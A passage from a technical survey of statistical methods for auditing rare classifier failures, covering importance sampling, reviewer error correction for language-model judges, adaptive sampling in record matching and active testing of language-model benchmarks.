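They suggest applying the formula to the weights of the failures alone. By this measure, the 195 relevant messages sampled in the legal search for prepay transactions were equivalent to about 25 equally weighted ones, because one of them had a weight of 292. Twenty-five equally weighted relevant messages would give a standard error of about 20% of the total, and the actual figure was 19%. But if that one message had not been sampled, the measure would have been close to 195 and the estimate would have looked far more reliable than it was.

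Kish's version is still useful for detecting extreme weights, and it would have revealed the problem at $\gamma = 4$. Pinterest's dashboards show it alongside the share of violations in the sample and the width of the interval. An auditor should choose between designs by comparing their interval widths on a simulated pile.

### A score that gets worse with age

A classifier's scores become less informative as content changes. Dobi and colleagues tested the effect by keeping the simulated items and their labels but drawing new scores that separated violations from harmless items less well. They left $\gamma$ at 1.

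| Drift | Average score of violations | Average score of harmless items | Violations in the sample | Bias | Interval width | ESS as a share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.9% | −0.2% | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Moderate | 0.57 | 0.23 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.27 | 0.43 |
| Severe | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.8% | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.49 |

The bias is small, as expected with reweighting, but the estimates became less precise. Intervals became 27% and 63% wider, although even after severe drift they were about 12% narrower than with sampling by views alone. Effective sample size rose slightly, so an operator who watched only that figure would have missed the loss of precision.

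When Pinterest updates the classifier, it runs the audit with both the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree. So far the differences have been modest changes in the width of the interval.

The simulated drift is mild, even in the case labelled severe. It weakens the scores of all violations smoothly and never pushes a group of them to the bottom. In the severe case, only about 0.3% of violations score below 0.05, compared with 5% of harmless items, so the lowest scores are still the safest. The test therefore doesn't show how an audit would perform if the classifier had a blind spot, which the case of harm filters covers. If a tenth of violating views had a score of 0.001, about 98 simulated audits in 100 would include none of them. Their estimates would be about 10% too low on average, and their intervals would not reflect the error.

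The floor $\varepsilon$ would not help, because the simulation sets it at one millionth. When $\nu$ is 1, adding a floor is equivalent to making some of the draws by views alone, as in defensive importance sampling. The share of these draws is $\varepsilon$ divided by the average of $s^{\gamma}+\varepsilon$ over all views, or about five in a million here. A floor of 0.02 would raise the share to 9% with almost no loss of precision. A floor of 0.2 would raise it to half, but the interval would be about 35% narrower than with sampling by views, instead of 46%. Dobi and colleagues recommend a small value below the lowest observed score, which gives every item some chance of selection, though usually a negligible one.

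### When a language model does the reviewing

Suppose that the reviewing model recognises a share $r$ of violations and wrongly calls a share $f$ of harmless views violations. If the true rate is $\theta$, the audit measures on average

$$\theta_L = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

At a true rate of 0.1%, with $f$ also 0.1% and $r$ at 90%, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. False positives add about 0.1 percentage points, while missing a tenth of the violations subtracts only 0.01. At a true rate of about 1%, the two errors would cancel out.

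Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}.$$

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) proposed this correction for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the example, (0.19% − 0.1%)/(0.9 − 0.001) recovers the true 0.1%. But if the auditor believed $f$ was 0.15%, the result would be 0.04%, and at 0.2% it would be negative.

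Such results occur in papers that use the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured its model's false-positive rate on 94 pairs of items and found three errors, or 3.2%. It therefore sets any corrected rate to zero when the measured rate is below 3.2%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one dataset fell below zero because one error rate was estimated from three labels. The correction also fails when the reviewing model reports nothing, as in one test in *Catching One in Five* (2026), because many different true rates could produce a measured rate of zero.

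### Measuring the reviewer's error rates

The $r$ and $f$ in the formula are averages over views. If the reviewing model makes more mistakes on borderline content, its error rates on a test set will depend on how much borderline content the set contains. Suppose 1% of harmless views are borderline, and the model wrongly labels 2% of those and 0.05% of the rest as violations. The average $f$ is then 0.07%. If half the harmless items in a test set were borderline, the measured $f$ would be about 1%, and using it in the correction would give a negative prevalence for any rare violation.

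*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets. In one policy area, GPT-5.4's false-positive rate on such a set was 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, so the human rate was at least 2.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 3.3 points higher than the human's, so it was at least 6%. If false positives were that common on ordinary content, they would far outnumber real violations of any rare kind. The test sets are useful for comparing models as reviewers, but the error rates measured on them shouldn't be used in the correction.

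Dobi and colleagues therefore send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and weight their verdicts by the same $1/p_i$ as the main estimate. This gives $r$ and $f$ for the content people viewed and shows whether they have changed, which matters when a company switches models. On the test set above, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 18 percentage points more of the violations than Claude Opus 4.6, so the effect of switching between them could be mistaken for a change in harm.

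To estimate a small $f$, such as 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people have to review about 100,000 harmless views drawn at random. They could estimate a true rate of 0.1% just as precisely by reviewing 100,000 random views without the language model. The correction therefore saves human work only if the error rates stay stable enough to reuse on later days.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers an alternative, PPI++. It starts with the failure rate in the part of the sample that people labelled. It then takes the failure rate in the test sample based on the model's labels, subtracts the equivalent rate in the human-labelled part, and adds a multiple of the difference. The method doesn't need separate values of $r$ and $f$, but when failures are rare, the human-labelled part must still be large enough to contain some.

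A less laborious remedy is for people to check every item that the model labels as a violation. At the error rates above, that would be about 19 items a day in a sample of 10,000 views drawn by views alone. Pinterest does this selectively, when the measured rate jumps. It runs the model again on the same items and sends experts the labelled violations that most influence the estimate. As in the legal appeals, this removes false positives but leaves overlooked violations uncounted.

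Pinterest publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and applies the correction only when $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human verdicts approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. The first threshold allows an estimate to be up to about 10% too high. A constant error of that size would not set off a false alarm but would matter to anyone who wanted to know how many violations people saw.

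## Rare classifier errors at Amazon and in record matching

Pinterest fixes its sampling formula in advance and uses the classifier's raw score. If an auditor could convert that score into a correct probability of error for every item, the variance formula would directly give the best sampling rule. Classifiers' probabilities are often wrong, so researchers have tried correcting them as labels arrive or using strata to limit their effect. Most of this work estimates a classifier's overall error rate, or a measure that combines misses with false alarms. An audit of unflagged outputs is a special case in which only misses count as errors.

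### Sampling by the classifier's own doubt

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, considered an operator who receives a finished classifier, such as a spam filter, and needs to know its error rate on current data. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the classifier is wrong about item $x$, and $R$ its overall error rate. For large samples, the distribution that minimises the variance is

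$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{e(x)(1-R)^2 + (1-e(x))R^2}.$$

An item's loss is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the expression under the root is the expected squared gap between the loss and $R$. The rule differs from the square-root rule in the YouTube case mainly in its second term, which keeps some reviews for items the classifier almost certainly got right. These items matter because the estimator divides by the total weight of the sample, as Pinterest's does. If the auditor knew which items were errors, half of the draws under this rule would be errors, in line with Owen's result for ratio estimators.

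$e(x)$ is unknown before the review, so Sawade and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's predicted probabilities. If a filter labels an email spam with a predicted probability of 0.9, the estimate of $e(x)$ is 0.1. They estimate $R$ by averaging these values over the whole pool. For a two-class classifier, the items closest to the threshold are the most likely to be sampled.

They tested the rule on emails received between June 2007 and October 2008. A filter trained on the emails up to February 2008 misclassified 2.45% of the later ones. Estimates from 70 labels chosen by the rule were about as accurate as estimates from 200 random labels. The rule also did better than random sampling when a classifier trained on one collection of handwritten digits was used to distinguish 4s from 9s in another.

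The rule did worse with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every word in an email as independent evidence and so tends to produce extreme probabilities. Naive Bayes gave some wrong labels very high probabilities, and the rule rarely selected those errors.

Overconfidence distorts both $e(x)$ and $R$, because the rule computes them from the same probabilities. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 2% of items. If it estimates $R$ correctly, the rule samples an item with an even chance of error about 35 times as heavily as one to which the classifier assigns no chance of error. If it estimates $R$ as 0.1%, the ratio rises to about 700. Confident mistakes then seldom enter the sample, and each one that does carries a very large weight.

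The rule therefore needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that among items given a 2% chance of error, about 2% are errors. Sawade and colleagues advise fitting a regression to convert raw scores into probabilities, but this requires labelled items that resemble the ones under audit. *Active Testing* (2021) instead uses a second model to predict outcomes, an approach discussed in the case on language-model benchmarks.

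### Learning match rates while sampling

Record matching, or entity resolution, means deciding whether two database entries describe the same person, product or publication. Matches are rare among the possible pairs. If two shops each list the same 1,000 products, there are a million pairs and 1,000 matches, or one match per 1,000 pairs. With 10,000 products each, one pair in 10,000 is a match.

This makes uniform sampling almost useless for estimating recall, the share of true matches that the software found. If recall is 80%, a standard error of five percentage points requires a sample with 64 true matches. At one match in 3,000 pairs, people would have to label about 192,000 pairs.

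Marchant and Rubinstein (*In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, 2017) group the pairs into strata by similarity score and use the scores to make a first estimate of each stratum's match rate. These rates determine the sampling distribution. The program draws a pair, a person labels it, and the program updates the rates and the distribution before the next draw. Each label keeps the weight $p/q$ from the distribution used to draw its pair, even if later updates change that pair's chance of being drawn.

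An estimate from a design that changes in response to its own results may seem suspect. It is sound because the auditor settles each distribution before seeing the next label. Let $q_j$ be the distribution for draw $j$, and let $f$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, as in the YouTube case. Given everything the auditor has seen so far, the average contribution of the next draw is

$$\sum_x q_j(x)\,f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q_j(x)} = \sum_x p(x)f(x) = \mu.$$

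Each draw therefore gives the right estimate on average, however the earlier labels shaped $q_j$. The next error averages zero whatever the previous errors were, so errors from different draws are uncorrelated and their running total is a martingale. The average error shrinks to zero as labels accumulate, provided that every failure keeps some chance of selection and the average squared weight stays bounded. Marchant and Rubinstein prove this for a wide class of performance measures in *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), and their method also lets the auditor label pairs in batches. Their formula sets a small minimum for the sampling probabilities to meet both conditions.

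An auditor who changes the design but then uses each stratum's raw failure rate loses this protection. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is a failure, and the auditor starts with 100 reviews and adds 10,000 more only if the first 100 turn up a failure. About 99% of such audits find no failures and estimate a rate of zero. In the other 1%, the extra reviews bring the estimate down to about two in 10,000. The average estimate across all audits is about a fiftieth of the true rate.

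The proof also assumes that the number of labels does not depend on the results. An auditor who stops as soon as the estimate looks low enough will underestimate the failures, even with the right weights.

### When adapting helps

Marchant and Rubinstein tested the later method on seven public datasets, four of them from record matching. The last column below follows from their figures. (The paper defines the ratio in the fourth column the other way round, but the numbers only make sense as negatives per positive.)

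| Dataset | Task | Items | Negatives per positive | Positives in 2,000 random labels, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abt-buy | record matching | 53,753 | 1,075 | 1.9 |
| amzn-goog | record matching | 676,267 | 3,381 | 0.6 |
| dblp-acm | record matching | 53,946 | 2,697 | 0.7 |
| restaurant | record matching | 149,747 | 3,328 | 0.6 |
| safedriver | insurance claims | 178,564 | 27 | 73 |
| creditcard | fraud | 85,443 | 580 | 3.4 |
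| tweets100k | sentiment | 20,000 | 1.0 | 1,005 |

They estimated each classifier's F1 score, which is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of positives the classifier found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. They ran each method 1,000 times and compared mean squared errors, the average of the squared gap between the estimate and the truth, after 2,000 labels. The adaptive method was best or tied for best on every dataset except dblp-acm.

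On the abt-buy dataset, uniform sampling and proportional stratified sampling had mean squared errors at least ten times those of the methods that favour likely matches. Where positives were less rare, uniform sampling was competitive. Importance sampling with a fixed distribution did about as well as the adaptive methods when the classifier's scores already gave accurate probabilities, so adapting helps mainly by correcting poor scores.

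The program divided each dataset into 256 score bands, so 2,000 labels averaged about eight per band. Sharing information between neighbouring bands usually improved the estimates. Sharing is sensible if match rates change smoothly with the score, but it could mislead an auditor if failures form an isolated cluster at low scores.

These results come from fairly small pools. The abt-buy data contain about 50 matches, and a pair that is drawn again needs no new label. A sampler that favours high scores can soon draw many of the matches it is likely to find. Among millions of outputs, far more of the failures would remain unreviewed.

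### Calibrating with a few hundred labels

In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) also estimate F1, using fewer than 300 labels, for image classifiers of categories that make up at most 0.1% of a dataset. For this estimate, it is best to sample the items a classifier rejects by the square-root rule, based on each item's probability of being positive.

The method gets these probabilities from isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. The first curve uses the classifier's own decisions in place of labels. The program samples ten items with the resulting probabilities. After people label them, it refits the curve and draws a batch twice as large. It gives the initial curve some weight in the early rounds because a curve based on ten labels is unstable. The final estimate averages the last few rounds.

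Poms and colleagues report that on two large image collections, competing methods needed up to ten times as many labels as their own to produce equally good estimates. In some cases, their method's estimate of F1 had a variance of 0.005 (a standard error of about 0.07) with 100 labels.

Part of the efficiency comes from ignoring most of the pool. If the classifier calls $n$ items positive, the first round draws only from the $6n$ items with the highest scores, and the limit rises by $3n$ each round. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave out misses and bias the estimate, but consider the bias small compared with the reduction in variance.

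That may be an acceptable tradeoff for estimating F1, but not for counting misses. Suppose the filter in the million-output example flagged another 1,000 outputs, 620 of them failures. By the fifth round, after about 300 labels, the method would draw from the 18,000 highest-scoring outputs. These include the 200 misses near the threshold and about seven from the middle band, but exclude the other 173. Even with correct labels for all 18,000, the method would estimate F1 as 0.68, when the true value is 0.62. That gap is similar to the standard error with 100 labels, but the method would also estimate 207 misses instead of 380.

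### Strata with importance sampling inside them

A company that sends items to reviewers in a single batch cannot adjust the sampling after each label. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, propose a design for this situation. Both work at Amazon. Their method divides the items into strata, gives each stratum its proportional share of the labels, and favours likely errors within each stratum. The estimated error rate is

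$$\hat\varepsilon = \sum_j W_j\,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k=1}^{n_j} z_{jk}\,\frac{p_j(x_{jk})}{q_j(x_{jk})},$$

where $W_j$ is stratum $j$'s share of all items, $n_j$ is its number of labels, and $z_{jk}$ is 1 if the classifier was wrong about the $k$th item drawn there. Under $p_j$, every item in the stratum has the same chance, while $q_j$ is proportional to a power of the score. The strata can use information that the score lacks, such as the version of the model that handled the item.

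Let $T_j$ be the variance of one reweighted draw in stratum $j$, and $\varepsilon_j$ the error rate there. The combined design has variance $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j W_jT_j$. $T_j$ would be $\varepsilon_j(1-\varepsilon_j)$ with ordinary random draws inside each stratum. The combined design therefore has lower variance than stratification alone if favouring high scores lowers the weighted average of $T_j$. $T_j$ can rise in some strata as long as the weighted reductions in others are larger.

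The comparison with importance sampling alone is more complicated. Let $r_j$ be the share of draws that importance sampling over the whole pool would put in stratum $j$. The combined design is at least as precise if

$$\sum_j W_j\left(\frac{W_j}{r_j}-1\right)T_j + \mathrm{Var}_r\!\left(\frac{W_j\,\varepsilon_j}{r_j}\right) \ge 0.$$

The second term is the variance of the bracketed quantity when stratum $j$ is drawn with probability $r_j$. It is the gain from fixing the number of labels in each stratum instead of leaving it to chance, and it is never negative. The first term can be negative, because proportional allocation takes labels away from strata where sampling by score would have concentrated them.

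The condition in the paper is different and appears to be wrong. Its first term is $\sum_j (r_j-W_j)T_j$, because the proof treats the ratio $p/q$ over the whole pool as if it equalled $p_j/q_j$ within a stratum. The million outputs provide a counterexample. If the strata are the three score bands and all outputs in a band have the same score, the paper's condition holds, so the combined design should have the smaller standard error. But the combined design is then just proportional allocation, which has a standard error of 354, compared with 242 for importance sampling by the square-root rule.

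An auditor can avoid the problem by giving stratum $j$ a share $r_j$ of the labels instead of $W_j$. The first term then disappears, so apart from rounding, adding strata can't make importance sampling less precise. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro use proportional allocation because Neyman's formula depends on variances that are unknown before labelling. The shares $r_j$ can be computed before labelling, since they depend only on the scores.

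### Results on six datasets

The paper compares designs by relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the design being tested. At an efficiency of 2, random sampling would need about twice as many labels to reach the same precision. All the tests concern overall error rates, which include false alarms as well as misses.

| Data | Items | Error rate | Labels | Strata alone | Importance sampling alone | Combined |
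|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 285 | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits | 899 | 3.78% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Proprietary | 342,035 | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
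| Proprietary | 342,035 | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

On MNIST, nearly all of the gain came from sampling by score. Stratifying by the digit that the model predicted gave no gain by itself and added only a little to importance sampling. The exponent on the score mattered more. The table uses an exponent of 0.25, and changing it to 0.5 increased the combined design's efficiency from 8.97 to 14.36. With the same 100 labels, Marchant and Rubinstein's adaptive method reached 10.31, which is better than the combined design with an exponent of 0.25 but worse than with 0.5.

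On Digits, adding strata reduced the efficiency from 3.44 to 2.20. For other strata and a higher exponent, the paper's appendix lists efficiencies of 1.65 and 1.13 with the same number of labels, but the same mean squared error for both designs. At least one of these two efficiencies must be wrong, so the Digits results are less trustworthy than the others.

The proprietary dataset comes from an unnamed industrial system, and the paper does not say whether it is Amazon's. At a 0.44% error rate, 500 random labels contain about two errors. The combined design has an efficiency of 6.32, so 500 labels chosen that way give about the same precision as 3,200 random ones, and the interval is about 40% as wide as with 500 random labels. With 2,500 labels, importance sampling alone appears slightly better than the combined design, but the standard errors of the two efficiencies are 0.53 and 0.92, so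 the difference could be due to chance.

The gain from strata alone is surprising, because proportional allocation usually barely helps when errors are rare. By the variance formula, an efficiency of 2.57 means that the average error lies in a stratum where about 60% of predictions are wrong. The strata combined the model's version with its predicted class, so most of the errors were probably in a class that the model seldom predicts and usually gets wrong. In a harm filter, such errors would be false alarms among flagged outputs, so much of the gain might disappear in an audit of unflagged outputs alone.

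### Why importance sampling did worse than random

On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone had an efficiency of 0.92 (standard error 0.07), so it was less precise than choosing cases at random. This single result is weak evidence, but Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried eight sample sizes from 30 to 100, and the efficiency was below 1 in seven of them.

The likely cause is a sampling score that is a poor guide to the classifier's errors. On Digits and MNIST, the sampling distribution favoured items the model was unsure about. On the breast cancer data, it used the classifier's score to the power 0.8. If that score is the predicted probability of one diagnosis, it is highest for the cases where the classifier is most confident of that diagnosis. The classifier made about seven errors, and these are more likely to have middling scores.

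How much a bad score costs depends only on the errors. If $A$ is the average of $p/q$ over all the errors, the relative efficiency of importance sampling is

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{A-\varepsilon}.$$

Random sampling gives every error a ratio of 1, so a score improves precision only if it brings $A$ below 1. An efficiency of 0.92 implies that $A$ was about 1.08, though the estimate was still right on average.

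Adding strata raised the efficiency to 1.65. The strata combined four bands of cell-nucleus perimeter with three bands of score, which ensured that cases with middling and low scores received their share of the 50 labels. The adaptive method reached 1.22, presumably because the labels gradually corrected the score. Using the classifier's uncertainty from the start would have been a simpler remedy.

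Among unflagged outputs, an error is simply a failure, whose probability the score already estimates, so this mismatch doesn't arise. But $A$ is an average of ratios, so a few failures with very low scores can outweigh many with high scores. If 95% of failures are three times as likely to enter the sample as under random sampling, and the other 5% are one-thirtieth as likely, $A$ is about 1.8 and the audit is little more than half as efficient as a random one.

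## Language-model benchmarks: choosing test items with a second model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or texts for measuring how well a model performs. Someone has to supply the correct answers, which for graduate-level science questions means paying experts. An evaluator with a small budget can label only some of the items and has to estimate the model's average performance from those.

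Sawade and colleagues used a classifier's own uncertainty to choose which items to label, and their rule rarely picked the mistakes of an overconfident classifier. Later researchers use a second model to predict the first one's errors. An auditor of unflagged outputs could do the same, but missed failures are far rarer than wrong answers on a benchmark, so not all of these methods are worth adopting.

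### Predicting the loss on each item

The procedure in *Active Testing* uses two models, the target being evaluated and a surrogate that predicts the correct answers. The loss on an item can be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, as before, or the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the target gave to the correct answer. The log loss is 0.01 if that probability was 99% and 4.6 if it was 1%.

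The evaluator works through these steps:

1. The surrogate gives a probability to each possible answer to every unlabelled item.
2. The evaluator uses those probabilities to calculate the target's expected loss on each item.
3. The evaluator draws one item with probability proportional to its expected loss, subject to a small minimum.
4. A person labels the item, which reveals the actual loss.
5. The evaluator retrains the surrogate with the new label, if that is affordable, and goes back to the first step.

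When the budget runs out, the evaluator averages the losses, using weights that correct for the unequal chances of selection.

With the log loss, an item has a high expected loss if the target and surrogate disagree about it or if both are unsure. A target used as its own surrogate cannot disagree with itself, so the evaluator can rely only on the target's uncertainty. For one neural network trained on 250 pictures of clothing, using the network as its own surrogate gave worse estimates than random sampling. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a simpler kind of classifier that makes different mistakes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network's own probabilities underestimated its loss on some images by orders of magnitude. A group of separately trained networks avoided most of those errors. With such groups as surrogates, evaluators needed about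 a quarter as many labels as random sampling required on the simpler image sets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

### Weights for draws without replacement

Benchmarks are small. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items, so drawing the same item twice would waste part of the budget. But if each item can come up only once, every draw changes the chances of the items that remain, and the weights have to allow for this. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived the weights that *Active Testing* uses:

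$$\hat R = \frac{v_1\ell_1 + v_2\ell_2 + \dots + v_M\ell_M}{M}, \qquad v_m = \frac{(M-m) + (N-M)\,r_m}{N-m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in the pool, $M$ is the number of labels, $\ell_m$ is the loss on the $m$th item drawn, and $q_m$ is the probability with which the evaluator drew that item from the $N-m+1$ items then remaining. Uniform sampling would give each remaining item a probability of $1/(N-m+1)$, and $r_m$ is that probability divided by $q_m$. If $q_m$ equals the uniform probability, $r_m$ and the weight $v_m$ are both 1. If $q_m$ is higher, the weight is below 1.

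Suppose a pool has three items, A, B and C. The target is wrong about A and right about the others, so its error rate is 1/3. The surrogate predicts that the target is more likely to be wrong about A than about the others. The evaluator draws two items, with A always twice as likely to be drawn as each of the others. The table compares these weights with a plain average and with the ordinary importance weights $1/(Nq_m)$.

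| Items drawn, in order | Probability | Plain average | Ordinary importance weights | Weights from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B or C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| B or C, then A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| B and C | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average estimate | | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The plain average is 25% too high because the item that the target got wrong is more likely to be sampled. Ordinary importance weights give an estimate that is 25% too low because the second draw can't pick the first item again. The weights from the formula give the right answer on average, with a standard error of 0.15, compared with 0.24 for two items drawn at random.

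To see where the formula comes from, consider what the evaluator knows after draw $m$. The losses on the earlier items are certain, and dividing the new loss by its probability gives an unbiased estimate of the total for all the items that had remained. The sum of the two, divided by $N$, is therefore right on average:

$$a_m = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\ell_m}{q_m} + \sum_{t<m}\ell_t\right).$$

A simple average of the $M$ values of $a_m$ would also be unbiased, but it would give too much weight to items drawn early. Farquhar and colleagues combine these values in proportions that make $v_m$ average 1 at every position, which lowers the variance under a mild condition. They call this the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). As the number of labelled items approaches the size of the pool, all the weights approach 1.

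In an audit of 3,000 outputs from a million, the correction for earlier draws makes little difference. The factor $(N-M)/(N-m)$, which multiplies $r_m$, stays within 0.3% of 1, so an auditor can use the ordinary weights from the YouTube case.

### A fixed surrogate for language models

Retraining a large language model after every label would cost most evaluators more than they could save. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead use in-context learning. They put 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt, or five for one dataset with long questions, and then leave it unchanged, so the surrogate has to process each item in the pool only once.

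The experiments evaluated Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters and the smaller Gemma 3 4B. They estimated average log loss on pools of 2,200 to 10,000 items. Across four datasets, several versions of Llama 2 and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error was 32% compared with random sampling.

The next table, calculated from their detailed results, shows how much that figure varies. The surrogate is always the 70B model with examples in its prompt, and both targets have the same examples in theirs.

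| Dataset | 7B target, 100 labels | 7B target, 400 labels | 70B target, 100 labels | 70B target, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news, by sentiment | −70% | −70% | −51% | −44% |
| Sentences, subjective or objective | −72% | −65% | −24% | −24% |
| Forum posts, hate speech or not | −36% | −35% | −5% | +3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −57% | −54% | +10% | +40% |
| SST-2 (film reviews, by sentiment) | −32% | −3% | +78% | +243% |

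The method works well when a strong model helps evaluate a weaker one. In the last two columns, the surrogate is the target itself, and the results are much less reliable. For the 70B target on MMLU with 100 labels, Gemma 3 4B was a better surrogate than either Llama model and reduced the error by 17%, although it was less accurate than the target. Berrada and colleagues attribute this to Gemma being from a different model family.

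The hate-speech posts are the closest to an audit for harm, but even there, 11% of the sentences are hate speech and the 70B target model misclassifies about one sentence in ten.

Wrong labels caused the failure on SST-2. On 45 of the 10,000 sentences, the target gave the labeled answer a probability below 0.7% (a log loss above 5). Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of these sentences had the wrong label. The 45 sentences account for at least 12% of the target's total loss, but the surrogate predicts almost no loss on them, so they are rarely sampled and get large weights when they are. The three tobacco documents distorted the legal estimate in a similar way.

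The problem disappeared when Berrada and colleagues removed every sentence with a log loss above 3. An auditor should not copy this step, because about a third of the removed sentences had correct labels. The target was confidently wrong about those sentences, and an audit is meant to find such errors.

### Benchmarks with longer answers

In those tests the models answered with a single word, whose probability the evaluator can read off directly. Many newer benchmarks have the model write out its reasoning first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried to adapt LURE to such benchmarks by sampling according to the surrogate's average uncertainty about each successive piece of text. With 100 labels, this did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. One reason they give is that a model can phrase the same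 answer in many ways, which raises its uncertainty about the words even when the meaning is not in doubt. The other is that language models are overconfident, so most of the uncertainty values are low and close together.

They next tried semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the evaluator groups the answers that mean the same. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

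$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Semantic entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and 0.61 if seven are B and three are D. But LURE with semantic entropy did no better than random sampling either.

Liu and colleagues blame LURE's weights, which become very large when the surrogate is sure of an answer and the target is not. They therefore use semantic entropy only to form five strata. One holds the questions on which the surrogate's answers all agree, and the other questions go into four groups of equal size. The number of labels in stratum $h$ is

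$$m_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right),$$

where $p_h$ is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common one. This is Neyman's formula with the surrogate's consistency in place of the target's unknown accuracy, plus a constant. Without the constant, the stratum of unanimous answers would get only the minimum of one label, even though ten identical answers can all be wrong.

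The table shows how many labels each method needs to reach the same mean squared error.

| Benchmark | Surrogate | Target | Random sampling | Their method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 2B | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL 2B | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

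The method improves modestly on random sampling, and better allocation could add little. In one test on MMLU-Redux, its mean squared error averaged 83.7% of that of random sampling, compared with 82.8% for an allocation based on the target's true results and 91.4% for proportional allocation with the same strata. These figures are uncertain by a few points, since at 100 labels the method did better (80.7% against 85.7%) than the allocation based on true results, which should have been the best possible.

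The stratified estimator also weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the results don't show that weighting is the problem. Its weights are more even than LURE's. The square root is never above 0.5, so the constant of 0.75 keeps the highest sampling rate within 1.7 times the lowest. A larger minimum probability would also make LURE's weights more even, but Liu and colleagues do not report testing this.

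### Predicting every item, then correcting

So far the surrogate has only influenced which items people label. Its predictions for the unlabelled items can also enter the estimate. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, recommend the difference estimator from survey statistics for evaluators who have already labelled a random sample:

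$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the result on item $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted result and $\pi_i$ is the item's inclusion probability. Suppose a model's predicted accuracy on all items is 80%. In a random sample of 100 items, its predicted accuracy is 79%, but it gets only 74 right. The predictions are five points too high in the sample, so the evaluator lowers the overall estimate from 80% to 75%.

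The estimator is unbiased however bad the predictions are, because the weighted sample estimates the total prediction error and corrects for it. Its variance depends on the size of the differences $y_i-\hat y_i$ rather than on the results, so good predictions make it precise. For estimating an average from a random sample, it is the same as prediction-powered inference, a method that machine-learning researchers introduced in 2023. PPI++, the refinement described in the Pinterest case, relies less on the predictions if they are poor. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines such predictions with LURE, so the surrogate both selects the sample and contributes to the estimate.

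Leaving out the correction is risky. Berrada and colleagues tested an estimator that averages the surrogate's predicted losses. With their fixed surrogates, it did well for one target on the hate-speech posts but was clearly worse than LURE in the other tests.

Fogliato and colleagues compared several designs for estimating the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. They formed ten strata by predicted accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as random sampling. It needed about a fifth as many on a set of car photographs, but just as many on DMLab Frames, a set of scenes from a simulated environment. The difference estimator gave similar gains without strata, provided its predictions were calibrated. Adding it to a stratified sample gave almost no further gain.

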